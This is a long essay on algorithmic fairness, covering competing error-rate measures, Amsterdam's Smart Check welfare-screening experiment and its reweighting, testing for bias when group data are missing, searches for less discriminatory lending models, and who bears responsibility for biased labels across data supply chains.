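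The paper's example uses the Broward County records. Suppose society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, so courts detain everyone whose risk of committing one is above 25%. More Black defendants than white defendants have estimated risks above that level, and Black defendants have a higher false positive rate. The least harmful way to equalise the rates is to detain white defendants above 17% and Black defendants above 31%. (The paper prints these two figures the other way round, which contradicts its explanation.) Courts then detain some white defendants whose risk is below 25%, and release more high-risk Black defendants. If those released commit violence, their victims are likely to come from their own communities.

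Corbett-Davies and Goel add that a false positive rate can fall without anyone being treated better. If prosecutors began charging many more Black residents with minor drug offences and courts released them as low-risk, the false positive rate for Black defendants would drop, because the same number of wrongly detained people would be a smaller share of a larger group. A developer could also equalise the rates by making predictions worse. In the Broward data, this required reducing predictive performance for Black defendants from 0.76 to 0.57, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

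This is a strong argument against requiring equal error rates in every case. But it depends on accurate risk estimates and on errors harming everyone about equally. If police were 1.25 times as likely to arrest a Black reoffender as a white one, a Black defendant with a 31% risk of arrest would be no more dangerous than a white defendant with a 25% risk. A 25% threshold for both would then hold Black defendants to a stricter standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel recognise this problem and suggest predicting arrests for violent crimes, where they expect less bias. Bao and colleagues cite later evidence that even those arrest rates vary with race. Corbett-Davies and Goel also accept that detaining a Black defendant might do more social harm, which could justify different thresholds.

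Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of algorithmic bias encode the decision-maker's interests, such as profit, and that researchers should instead study how automated decisions affect people's welfare, within groups as well as between them. A bank that applies its most profitable lending threshold to everyone treats applicants consistently, but the threshold may still be far too strict for people who need a loan to repair a boiler.

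Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) move some way in this direction in a longer version of the 2018 paper. Using college admissions as an example, they show that several formal measures of fairness would produce a class both less diverse and less academically prepared than one chosen by pursuing those two goals directly. They recommend weighing the consequences of each policy openly. That is sensible when an institution will do it honestly, but outsiders may find a fixed measure easier to enforce. A failed Idaho bill would have required equal error rates for pretrial risk scores.

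### Who should make the choice?

The people an algorithm affects may care about different errors from the people who use it. A loan officer wants to know how many flagged applicants would in fact repay, while an applicant who would repay wants to know the chance of being wrongly refused. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists the users' interests, public perceptions of fairness and the law among the factors in choosing a measure, and notes that researchers have drawn up decision diagrams to guide the choice.

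A diagram can help a developer see the options, but it can't settle a dispute between applicants who fear wrongful refusals and taxpayers who fear bad debts. The city's managers, who answer for the fund, should decide after hearing from people who have applied to it. The developer should show them how many people each option would affect. "Forty reliable applicants in Riverside and a hundred in Northgate would lose a loan" is easier to discuss than a ratio. Applicants won't all agree with each other either, so the managers will still have to choose after consulting them.

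### Are the measures tests of fairness at all?

Some philosophers doubt that any of these measures defines fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that none of them, except possibly calibration, is even necessary for it. In a simple version of his argument, a blue room and a green room each hold 100 people, and each person carries a biased coin. An algorithm that knows every coin's bias predicts heads whenever heads is more likely. In the blue room, half the coins land heads 60% of the time and the other half 40%. In the green room, the figures are 90% and 10%.

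Both rooms have a base rate of 50%, and the algorithm applies the same rule to everyone, using the best possible information. Yet in the blue room it wrongly predicts heads for 20 of the 50 people whose coins land tails, a false positive rate of 40%. In the green room it does so for only 5 of 50, a rate of 10%. Even so, it is hard to say that the algorithm has wronged anyone.

According to a reply that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises, the measures are not necessary for fairness in every system, but Hedden's case does not carry over to most automated decisions today, and the measures might be necessary for some widely used systems. Real data do differ from coins, because a coin has a fixed bias that is available to the algorithm, while a borrower's estimated risk depends on which facts a clerk recorded. If the city's files are less informative about Northgate, these poor records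 put reliable applicants there at a disadvantage.

Calibration has its critics too. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* argues that people do not consider ordinary hiring unfair merely because it lacks calibration, and that there is no good reason to judge algorithms differently. Whether an algorithm is calibrated also depends on how the developer groups people. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race but not by sex, and only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every group a person belongs to.

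Adding more measures does not produce a complete test. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Smola and Smola (2026) prove that if the data for two groups differ at all, an algorithm can pass any finite list of fairness measures and still fail another. They count every difference between the groups' data as potential unfairness, a very demanding standard, and they show that approximate fairness remains possible. Still, their theorem is a good reason to distrust a company that tells a judge that satisfying one formula mathematically proves its algorithm is fair, a tactic Chiodo warns about. An algorithm could also have equal error rates and still treat everyone badly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* separates complaints about being treated worse than others from complaints about being treated worse than one should be, and measures that compare groups address only the first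 kind.

Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, suggests treating the measures as evidence of bias instead of as conditions a fair algorithm must meet. A careful developer would work this way. The approach also favours reporting several measures, since *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) warns that a single one can hide the trade-off practitioners most need to see. False positive rates of 20% and 5% would be a reason for the city to check whether clerks entered Northgate's payments late, or whether the files omit something that identifies its reliable borrowers, before anyone changes a threshold.

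## Can bias in existing records be detected and corrected?

Between 2019 and 2023, Amsterdam built a program to screen welfare applications, tested it for bias and corrected the bias it found. When staff tried the program on live applications, its errors fell more heavily on different people than before the correction. Few attempts at correction are so well documented. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of algorithms in use at public bodies are still comparatively rare.

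### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and may pass it to an investigator, who can request bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. The investigator finds nothing wrong in more than half of these cases. The city designed Smart Check to take over the caseworker's screening. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, catch a larger proportion of faulty applications and save €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

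The developers trained the program on 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses, but not sex, nationality, age or postcode. The label recorded whether an application had been "investigation worthy", which the city admitted was partly a matter of interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled investigation worthy, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

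A program trained on such a mixture will overestimate how common problems are. Suppose half of the training cases deserved investigation but only 7% of new applicants do. The odds of a problem are 1:1 in the training files and about 1:13 among new applicants, so the developer has to divide the odds implied by a score by 13. Smart Check flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. On these assumptions, a score of 0.56 would mean a 9% chance of a problem.

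The city knew its applicants' sex and nationality, so it could test for bias even though the program did not use them. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, published these results for the first version:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
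| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |

Flags were slightly more reliable for non-Dutch applicants. But among applicants with nothing to investigate, non-Dutch applicants were 1.7 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be flagged. Dividing each group's false positive share by its false positive rate shows that 53% of Dutch and 40% of non-Dutch applicants had nothing to investigate, so 47% and 60% deserved investigation. These base rates are so far above 7% that the people in the test are very unlikely to have been typical applicants.

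The city chose to equalise the false positive share across groups, to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. That share was about 30% higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch ones, and almost twice as high for people with a non-Western nationality as for those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The city also tested its caseworkers, which institutions rarely do, and found roughly the reverse pattern, with women and Dutch nationals wrongly flagged more often.

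### How reweighting works

A developer can correct bias by changing the training data, adding a fairness condition to the training, or adjusting the finished predictions. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) studied 204 software projects that used ready-made tools for this and found that developers often struggled to work out what fairness meant in their own setting.

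Amsterdam reweighted the training data so that some past cases counted for more than others. In the standard method, the developer sorts the cases by group and label. The weight for each combination is the number of cases there would be if group and label were unrelated, divided by the actual number. Suppose the files describe 500 Western and 500 non-Western applicants, and investigators labelled 200 of the Western applicants and 300 of the non-Western applicants as worth investigating. If group and label were unrelated, 250 applicants in each group would have that label.

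| | Actual cases | Cases if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 300 | 250 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 200 | 250 | 1.25 |

During training, a mistake on a case with a weight of 1.25 counts as 1.25 mistakes. Both groups now have the same weighted share of suspicious cases, so a feature that only reveals someone's nationality no longer helps to predict the label. Amsterdam adjusted its weights in the same directions.

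The method is convenient because it can be used without knowing which labels are wrong. For the same reason, it treats a gap caused by prejudice the same as one caused by a real difference in applications. If an investigator misjudged an applicant, the wrong label stays in the data and is only given less weight.

In the city's tests, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share after reweighting, and the program seemed to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers. However, the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, and so did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not examined. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that correcting for nationality might still leave some groups, such as migrant women, worse off.

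### The pilot

The city then ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected program. This time the program was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding applications that warranted investigation.

A threshold suited to the training files could explain the extra investigations, and the city could have raised that threshold. Nobody has established why the errors shifted to women and Dutch applicants. The developers had set the weights using old investigations, and the new applicants may have differed from the old ones in ways that affected the errors.

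Chance may also have played a part. Suppose the pilot had included 800 men and 800 women, and wrongly flagged 12.3% of the men and 15% of the women, a rate 22% higher for women. Even if the program treated the sexes identically in the long run, a gap at least that large in either direction would appear in about one pilot in nine. The result for women is therefore weak evidence of a lasting bias, but the city needed evidence of fairness and lacked it. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, said the team could not "definitely" rule out discrimination and wanted another year of tests. In November 2023 the official in charge of social affairs stopped the pilot, which had cost roughly €535,000. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, although it had measured bias in their decisions too and had not corrected it.

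Accounts of the pilot differ on some points. Lighthouse Reports dates it to June to August 2023, while the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. Lighthouse Reports writes that the program fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so nobody could compare the two, but the Pulitzer Center's article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the program. According to the register, staff checked flagged applications before any full investigation. If they checked only those, the city had no systematic way to count the problems the program missed.

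The register entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still describes it as treating groups more equally than the existing process and choosing cases better than staff. The early tests supported both claims, but the pilot's results, which the entry omits, did not. A page on Open Research Amsterdam likewise credits the city's Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates, with "valuable input". The council persuaded the developers to drop age and some other features, but in March 2022 it asked the city to abandon the experiment.

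Outside verification was limited. Data-protection law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so the journalists wrote tests, city staff ran them, and the journalists received only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as the first such arrangement the journalists know of. They had to trust the city's figures, though they saw no sign of tampering. But the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test files. Its new figures for the reweighted program also differed from those in its earlier report by more than rounding would explain, although the conclusions were much the same.

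### Does closing one gap always widen another?

Lighthouse Reports compares the city's efforts to a game of whack-a-mole and writes that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias according to another". It says this is mathematically guaranteed whenever base rates differ, but the impossibility theorem only rules out making all the measures equal at once.

The first model's own figures provide a counterexample to the journalists' claim. Keep the base rates at 47% and 60%, and imagine a better program that flags 36% of Dutch applicants, including 12.6% wrongly, and 51.5% of non-Dutch applicants, including 16% wrongly. All four gaps shrink:

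| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | First model | Better program |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18.5 | 15.5 |
| False positive rate | 18.0 | 15.9 |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| False positive share | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The better program also wrongly flags fewer people and misses fewer cases in both groups. Reweighting did not produce such a program, and the 15 features may not have contained enough information to build one. The trade-off the city faced did not result from arithmetic alone.

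In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) calculate where usefulness and equal selection rates must conflict. They measure usefulness as the share of suitable people an algorithm selects minus a multiple of the share of unsuitable people it selects. In the loan program from the previous section, with 1,000 applicants each from Northgate and Riverside, a perfect algorithm would approve the 500 applicants in Northgate and the 800 in Riverside who would repay. With the multiple set to one, equalising the approval rates with the smallest loss of usefulness would mean refusing 300 of Riverside's reliable applicants. The city would then approve 1,000 of the 1,300 reliable applicants and no defaulters, for a score of 77%.

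The actual program approves 89% of reliable applicants and 40% of defaulters, which gives it a score of 49%. Since this is well below 77%, some set of decisions would be just as useful and approve applicants from both districts at equal rates. A lender therefore cannot defend a disparity just by pointing out that base rates differ. But the calculation assumes that someone knows who will repay, so it doesn't guarantee that a developer could find those decisions using the city's files.

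### Testing when nobody recorded the groups

Existing records often omit people's ethnicity, religion or disability status, so a developer who relies on them cannot compare error rates between groups as Amsterdam did.

One way around this is to infer ethnicity from names and addresses, as Imai and Khanna's program does. The calculation starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to a minority, then adjusts it for where the person lives. If surname and address are unrelated among people of the same ethnicity, then

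odds of minority membership = odds given the surname × (share of the minority living in the district ÷ share of everyone else living there)

Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname belong to the minority, so the odds that the applicant does are 2:3. If 10% of the minority and 2% of other people live in the applicant's district, the odds rise fivefold to 10:3, a probability of 77%. The developer can then assign each person to the more likely group and compare error rates between the groups.

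Some people will be assigned to the wrong group. People change their names when they marry, and people with mixed ancestry may not fit either category. These errors usually make a disparity look smaller. Suppose a program wrongly flags 20% of reliable minority applicants and 5% of other reliable applicants. If 70% of those assigned to the minority and 10% of those assigned to the majority actually belong to the minority, the developer will measure rates of 15.5% and 6.5%, a gap of 9 points instead of the real 15.

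Errors in inferring ethnicity can also exaggerate a disparity. Suppose the city has 200 reliable minority applicants and 800 others, and the program wrongly flags 5% of the others. Half of the minority applicants live in a poor, mostly minority district, where the program wrongly flags 30% of them, and half live elsewhere, where it wrongly flags 10%. If the method identifies only those in the poor district and counts the rest among the others, it will measure a minority rate of 30% instead of 20%, and a gap of about 24 points instead of 15. A developer who reports an inferred disparity should therefore check the method on some people whose ethnicity is known, preferably from several districts.

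Asking people their ethnicity is more accurate than inferring it, but past borrowers have good reason to object. They applied for a loan and did not agree to be listed by ethnicity, and someone could later leak the list or use it to single people out. Dutch residents have particular reason to worry because, between about 2013 and 2019, the national government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child benefit fraud with the help of an algorithm that created risk profiles. Most of those parents were migrants or the children of migrants. Inferring ethnicity is also objectionable because it attaches a sensitive and possibly wrong label to people who never disclosed their ethnicity.

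But if nobody records ethnicity, nobody can show that the program treats a minority unfairly, and the minority's members are harmed. The arrangement between Amsterdam and the journalists suggests a compromise in which a statistics office holds the sensitive records, runs the developer's tests and returns only totals. The developer would then never learn any individual's ethnicity, though special legal rules may still apply. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) uses an "unsupervised" tool, which looks for patterns without being given the groups in advance. It can draw attention to people with unusual results, but somebody still has to find out who they are and whether the difference is unjust.

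### Many models, equal accuracy

If a program classifies ten loan applicants and gets eight right, the two mistakes could fall on any of 45 pairs of people. Programs with the same 80% accuracy can therefore treat individuals and whole groups very differently. Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. Small choices during training, such as the random starting point or the exact sample of records, can determine which program the developer gets.

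*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that firms in lending, housing and employment should have to look for a less discriminatory model before they deploy one. American disparate impact law, which covers neutral-looking practices that burden a protected group more, has usually required the person suing to identify a better alternative. Black and colleagues would give that task to the firm, because it has the data and already trains many models to find an accurate one. The firm would have to collect or infer group membership, compare models on disparities as well as accuracy, and record why it stopped searching. Critics in the financial industry reply that the search has no obvious end, since the next model might always be slightly better.

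The most prominent real search for a less discriminatory model concerned Upstart, an American company that uses machine learning to decide on loans. Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, monitored Upstart by agreement and found that its model approved Black applicants less often. The firm tried different combinations of features and training settings. It accepted an alternative as equally good if its performance fell within the margin of uncertainty around the original's, and found several that reduced the disparity. But the work took nearly two years, and by then Upstart had replaced the model. Upstart objected that the firm's approach would unacceptably compromise accuracy, and the two sides ended the monitorship in 2024 without agreeing on this point (Protect Borrowers, *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse*, 2024).

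Black and colleagues conclude that Upstart could have found an alternative sooner if it had searched from the start. That seems likely, but the case did not settle the two sides' disagreement over how much accuracy a lender may refuse to give up.

### What a search can achieve

Laufer and colleagues tested the simplest kind of search. They trained up to 100 models of the same type on slightly different samples, chose the one with the smallest gap in selection rates, and tested it again on new records. On the Adult income data, the gap fell by 4.5 percentage points for decision trees and by about one point or less for random forests, which combine many trees. The random forests also became slightly more useful. Logistic regression, a simpler method, became less useful as its gap narrowed by 1.7 points. On German Credit, which is much smaller and had little disparity to begin with, the search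 produced no improvement that the researchers could distinguish from chance.

The fresh records matter because the model that scores best out of 100 owes part of its score to luck. Without them, a firm could keep training models until one looked fair on a single set of records, and that model would probably be less fair in use. Luck can also lead a firm to reject a model that later proves fairer. With random forests, the chosen model had the smallest gap on the fresh records in only 30% to 37% of trials. Laufer and colleagues therefore warn against punishing a firm merely for rejecting a model that would have been fairer in hindsight.

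*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses the objection that such a search never ends. If a developer has trained 60 models in the same way, the 61st has only a 1 in 61 chance of being the best so far. If the smallest gap so far is 12 percentage points, the next model cannot reduce it by more than 12, so the expected gain is at most 12/61, or about 0.2 points. The paper turns this idea into a stricter rule that remains valid however often the developer checks the results. The developer decides in advance what gain would be too small to justify training another model, stops when the rule's upper limit on the gain falls below that threshold, and can show the calculation to a court.

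In the paper's experiments on income, employment and mortgage data, selection gaps often varied by about 20% between the best and worst models, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each new one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent. The researchers trained about four million models for an estimated $165, so cost is a poor reason not to train and compare many versions of a small model.

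But they trained each model on samples of at most 3,000 public records. Lenders may have millions, and repeated training tends to produce more similar models when there is more data. The Adult data also have the $50,000 threshold, which makes equal treatment appear to reduce accuracy unusually little. These results justify trying a few dozen models, but not expecting the same reductions at a bank. A developer who has stopped making progress can change the features or, as *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends, compare different types of model.

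American lenders now face less legal pressure to search for fairer algorithms. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that the federal consumer finance regulator will no longer use disparate impact under the main law against credit discrimination. The moral argument for searching does not depend on that law. A developer who could spare some people an undeserved refusal for a few dollars and no loss of accuracy would find it hard to justify not trying.

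### When correction is enough

Reweighting, a new threshold or a search among models can be enough to correct bias when the label records what the institution cares about and the files contain outcomes for the kinds of people the program will be used on. The smile detector that misses women is close to meeting these conditions, as is a loan program that makes more mistakes about seasonal workers, provided the files include those workers' repayment records. The developer should still test the corrected program on recent applicants before anyone relies on it, because Amsterdam's correction worked on old cases but failed on new ones.

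If earlier decisions determined whose outcomes could be observed, the developer may not be able to tell whether a correction has worked. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) shows that when algorithms are judged on accuracy and equal selection rates, it is sometimes possible to construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes would have been. For other measures, this requires assuming that among people with the same recorded features, those whom the institution selected were no different from the rest. That assumption would fail if, for example, loan officers chose applicants after conversations they didn't record.

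The remedy then is to collect new data. The city with the loan fund could lend to 100 randomly chosen applicants whom its officers would have refused. If the loans were $300 each and 40 people defaulted, the city would lose at most $12,000 and learn how often such applicants repay, which its files don't record. Amsterdam could have examined a random sample of applications, but this would have done people more harm. If 7% of applications have problems, finding 300 of them would take about 4,300 investigations, mostly of people who had done nothing wrong. Investigators could reduce the harm by checking papers the city already holds, without home visits or penalties.

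More data of the same kind will not help if the label is biased. To check for bias, the developer can take a few hundred old files, remove names and nationalities, and ask new reviewers to judge them. If the reviewers overturn "worth investigating" much more often for non-Dutch applicants, the city should relabel the cases before training a model, since reweighting cannot identify the people whom investigators misjudged. If the label measures the wrong thing, as medical cost did when it was used to measure illness, the developer needs a different label. Obermeyer and colleagues could build theirs from diagnoses already in the hospital's records, but a city that has recorded only its caseworkers' suspicions would first have to record what investigators find.

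## Who is responsible when many people contributed?

Suppose that two years after its loan program went into use, the city learns why applicants from Northgate scored so badly. Clerks in the fund's Northgate office recorded a default as soon as a payment was 30 days late, while clerks in its Riverside office waited 90 days. Of 1,000 past loans in Northgate, the clerks had marked 500 as defaults, but 150 of those borrowers caught up between day 30 and day 90. Under Riverside's rule, Northgate's default rate would have been 35% instead of 50%.

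At least five parties contributed to the refusals that followed, and each has a defense. The clerks who collected the data can say that nobody told them it would train a program. The records officer who merged the two offices' files into one table only combined what the clerks had sent. The developer trained the program on the label the city supplied. The fund's managers, who ordered the program, relied on the developer's expertise, and the loan officers followed the score. All of this may be true, and a refused applicant could go from one office to the next without finding anyone who accepts responsibility. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands.

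### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Helen Nissenbaum argued in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability, and described four barriers to it: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies these barriers to machine learning.

Responsibility was already hard to assign for ordinary software, because different teams write different parts and often borrow parts from elsewhere. Developers who use machine learning borrow more. They may take a dataset from one group and a pre-trained model from another. Somebody, often a large company, has trained such a model on general data so that others can adapt it. Its makers don't know how others will use it, and the developers who adapt it didn't see how it was trained. If a hiring tool built on the model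 is biased, the fault could lie with either group, or with others whose work the model's makers may have borrowed. Even so, Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem.

Programmers have long described bugs as a natural hazard that nobody can entirely prevent. The excuse is more plausible in machine learning, because a statistical program is almost certain to make some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Among 1,000 patients it will make about 60 errors, and its developers can dismiss each one as expected. But whoever decided that 94% was good enough can be asked to justify that decision.

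People also blame the computer itself, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting. Mathematics can be a scapegoat too. According to Cooper and colleagues, Northpointe answered the charge of bias in COMPAS by pointing out that measures of fairness are incompatible, but the company still had to choose which measure to satisfy.

Ownership without liability means companies claim strong rights over software and data but disclaim responsibility for what happens with them. A vendor may refuse an independent audit because its model is a trade secret, and its terms of use may deny liability for any harm, whether or not a court would enforce them.

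These barriers can be weakened. Many computer scientists have come to expect developers to look for unfair predictions and correct them, instead of dismissing them as bugs or as an unavoidable result of biased records. Cooper and colleagues would like the same expectation to apply to other harms, such as violations of privacy.

### When is a developer to blame for a flaw in someone else's data?

Nissenbaum took her account of blame from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that people are to blame for a harm when their faulty conduct caused it. Other philosophers put more weight on what people in a given relationship may demand of each other. These views, together with practical considerations, suggest five grounds for holding a developer responsible: causal contribution, knowledge, ability to prevent the harm, professional role, and benefit.

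Two hypothetical developers, Ana and Ben, inherit the same biased label. Ana's files include the date of every payment, but she doesn't make the short comparison that would show that the two offices recorded defaults differently. Ben can't make that comparison because the city has deleted the payment dates. He asks how the offices defined a default, and a manager sincerely but wrongly tells him that both waited 90 days.

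Both developers helped cause the outcome. The clerks' habit affected only old records until someone trained a program that applied it to new applicants. Ana and Ben might reply that the city would otherwise have hired someone else who would have used the same label, but that excuse would clear everyone who could be replaced, including the clerks and managers. A replacement for Ana might also have looked at the dates. But causation alone can't distinguish Ana from Ben, since each built the same program.

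They do differ in what they could have known. Neither knew about the flaw, but Ana could easily have found it and had reason to look, because a program can only be as good as the label it learns to predict. She is therefore culpable for not knowing. She could object that any flaw looks obvious afterwards, and that a file with 200 columns might contain hundreds of possible problems. It is therefore fair to judge her by what a competent developer would have checked beforehand. The definition of a default would have been one of the first things to check, well before something like an odd abbreviation in an unused column.

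Ben made a reasonable inquiry and received a false answer, so he is not to blame for his ignorance. If he had never asked, he would have been careless, but asking would have made no difference to the applicants. In that case, it seems right to criticise him for carelessness without blaming him for the refusals.

Ana could also have prevented the harm easily, by applying the 90-day rule to both offices and retraining the program. Ben could not correct the label, but he could see recorded default rates of 50% and 20%. He could have told the managers that he had only one person's word for the definition, and suggested that loan officers review refusals in Northgate by hand. A developer who cannot discover a flaw may still see signs of it, and then has some power to limit the damage.

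Their professional role matters because the managers hired a developer to judge things they couldn't judge themselves. The records officer saw the same dates as Ana but had no reason to know what a label does, so more is expected of Ana. Ben's role allows for mistakes, but it requires him to be honest about what he couldn't verify and to help correct the program once the facts are known.

Benefit is the weakest ground for blame. Ana, Ben and the clerks were all paid. Riverside applicants may have received loans that would otherwise have gone to Northgate, and they did nothing wrong. Benefit is more useful for deciding who should pay for repairs when nobody was at fault. The city gained more from the program than Ben did, so it should bear most of the cost of reopening old applications. Under strict liability, victims receive compensation without proving fault. Cooper and colleagues defend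 it when it falls on those best placed to prevent the harm. Their argument applies better to a city or a large vendor than to Ben.

Ana therefore shares the blame for the refusals with the managers who let two offices follow different rules. Ben is not to blame, but he still owes the city an explanation and some help. In discussing people who use flawed datasets, Peng and colleagues distinguish blame from responsibility, and that distinction fits Ben well.

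### What engineers take to be their job

Many engineers see their responsibilities more narrowly than this. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 engineers at companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers consistently acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but usually thought that someone else should deal with it at an earlier or later stage.

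Those who made general-purpose tools felt furthest from any harm. One compared the work to making equipment for producing pipes, which a customer then uses to make gun barrels. Another engineer had built a machine translation demonstration from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying software, because it came from an open-source project. He also left any bias in the translations to the client who would deploy the service, assuming that an engineer in that field would know about the problem. Widder and Nafus thought he was describing his job as he understood it rather than making excuses.

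Engineers closer to the final product could see its uses more clearly but still kept some distance. The technical lead at a company making virtual reality software for defence clients was relieved that programme managers stood between him and the customers. A student building software to detect cancer could not judge the limits of the X-ray images because he didn't know how the machine had produced them. Many developers who use existing data are in his position. Others had no time for such questions. One said that nobody above him had asked him to think about responsible AI, so it was not part of his working week. Some teams left ethics forms to contractors.

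Widder and Nafus attribute much of this to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts. Since the 1970s, programmers have designed each part so that others can use it without knowing how it works inside. This lets a small team build on the work of thousands of strangers, and some studies find that modular software is easier to repair. But engineers who work this way also learn to treat everything outside their own part as somebody else's concern, including the people the software may harm. The habit gets stronger as the number of clients grows. One participant knew all his current clients but expected to lose track of them if there were 10,000.

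The interviews also include engineers who acted on what they saw. One watched a prospective client's training videos and saw garment workers working from six in the morning to nine at night. The client wanted software to track their movements, which might have counted a rest as idleness. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client withdrew. Another engineer's team removed parts of a face-detection tool that would have made it easy to identify people. Others could still build that function, but it would take more work. Both engineers made harm less likely even though they didn't control the whole chain.

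The 27 volunteers, only one of them a woman, illustrate how a conscientious person can come to think that checking inherited data is not part of the job, but such a sample cannot show how common these attitudes are.

Widder and Nafus offer three remedies, which differ in how much of the modular system they would keep. Engineers could add what they know about a component's flaws to the notes that come with it. Companies could strengthen the links between stages, for example by asking suppliers whether people consented to the use of their data and putting the answers into contracts. Or developers could give up modular work and build for one group of people at a time. Widder and Nafus cite a team that met community health workers every week for 19 months, then every two weeks for six more, to design a patient intake form. Few companies would pay for that, but the city's developer could have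 spent a day in each of the fund's two offices and would probably have quickly learned about the 30-day rule.

### Longer supply chains

Tracing responsibility is harder when the contributors work for different companies. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used software to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents, dated from November 2022 to October 2026. Starting from 36 large model providers, they found about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after removing those that rarely appeared. The map includes investors, competitors and regulators, so these figures do not mean that thousands of companies contributed to any one product. It also omits private deals and links organisations, not individual datasets and models. Cen and colleagues consider such mapping a necessary step towards accountability, but an applicant refused by a program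 would still need to know which records had trained it.

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that companies increasingly train AI systems on the output of other AI systems. Many different sources could have produced the same output, so an investigator can't always trace an error back to its origin.

Hopkins and colleagues ask what can be done about a harm, which can be more useful than looking for a single culprit. They distinguish stopping the harm (recourse), correcting it (repair), compensating for it (reparation) and preventing it. In the loan case, the managers could stop using the score today, and the developer is the obvious person to correct the label. Only the city could compensate the refused applicants, and it could prevent a repeat by giving both offices the same written rule. Several people can have duties at once, and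 none needs to wait for agreement on who was to blame.

### Do the duties belong to organisations?

Some people think most of these duties belong to organisations because individual developers have too little power. An employer sets the deadlines, signs the contracts and decides which projects to accept. Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, reviews a 2023 study by Widder and colleagues in which software engineers readily identified ethical concerns but often could not resolve them. Some could not afford to lose their jobs, feared that other employers would blacklist them, or needed to stay for their visas. Blaming individuals can also suit a company, which can dismiss a junior employee and keep the practice that caused the harm.

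For *Beyond technical fixes*, Weaver (2026) interviewed nine data scientists who also taught the subject. Most wanted the organisation to be what she calls the custodian of ethics. One said that individuals working on several projects could make only a limited best effort. Another, faced with vague rules about handling data, admitted to taking "the path of least resistance". Only two clearly saw themselves as custodians, and one acknowledged that refusing work is easier for someone without financial worries. Weaver recruited participants through her professional network, so these proportions are a poor guide to practitioners in general, but the participants' reasons resemble those that Widder and Nafus heard.

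One of her cases further supports organisational rules. A company wanted to classify the actors in car advertisements by age, gender and race. One data scientist approved, because the results could help the company show people advertisements that represented them. A colleague refused to classify anyone by race, fearing that the company might later use the results to discriminate when hiring actors. Both acted on conscience, but if a company leaves such decisions to whoever is assigned the work, people in similar situations will be treated differently.

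But organisations depend on what their employees notice. Another of Weaver's interviewees described students who received data from a company that still identified people. The students saw nothing wrong with using the data as they were, because the company had supplied them. The company was at fault, and better internal checks might have stopped the release. Once the data were released, though, only the students were in a position to notice the problem, and they could have removed the names without anyone's permission. Ana is in a similar position. She needs no special authority to compare two columns of dates, and if she doesn't compare them, the city's managers won't know there is a decision to make.

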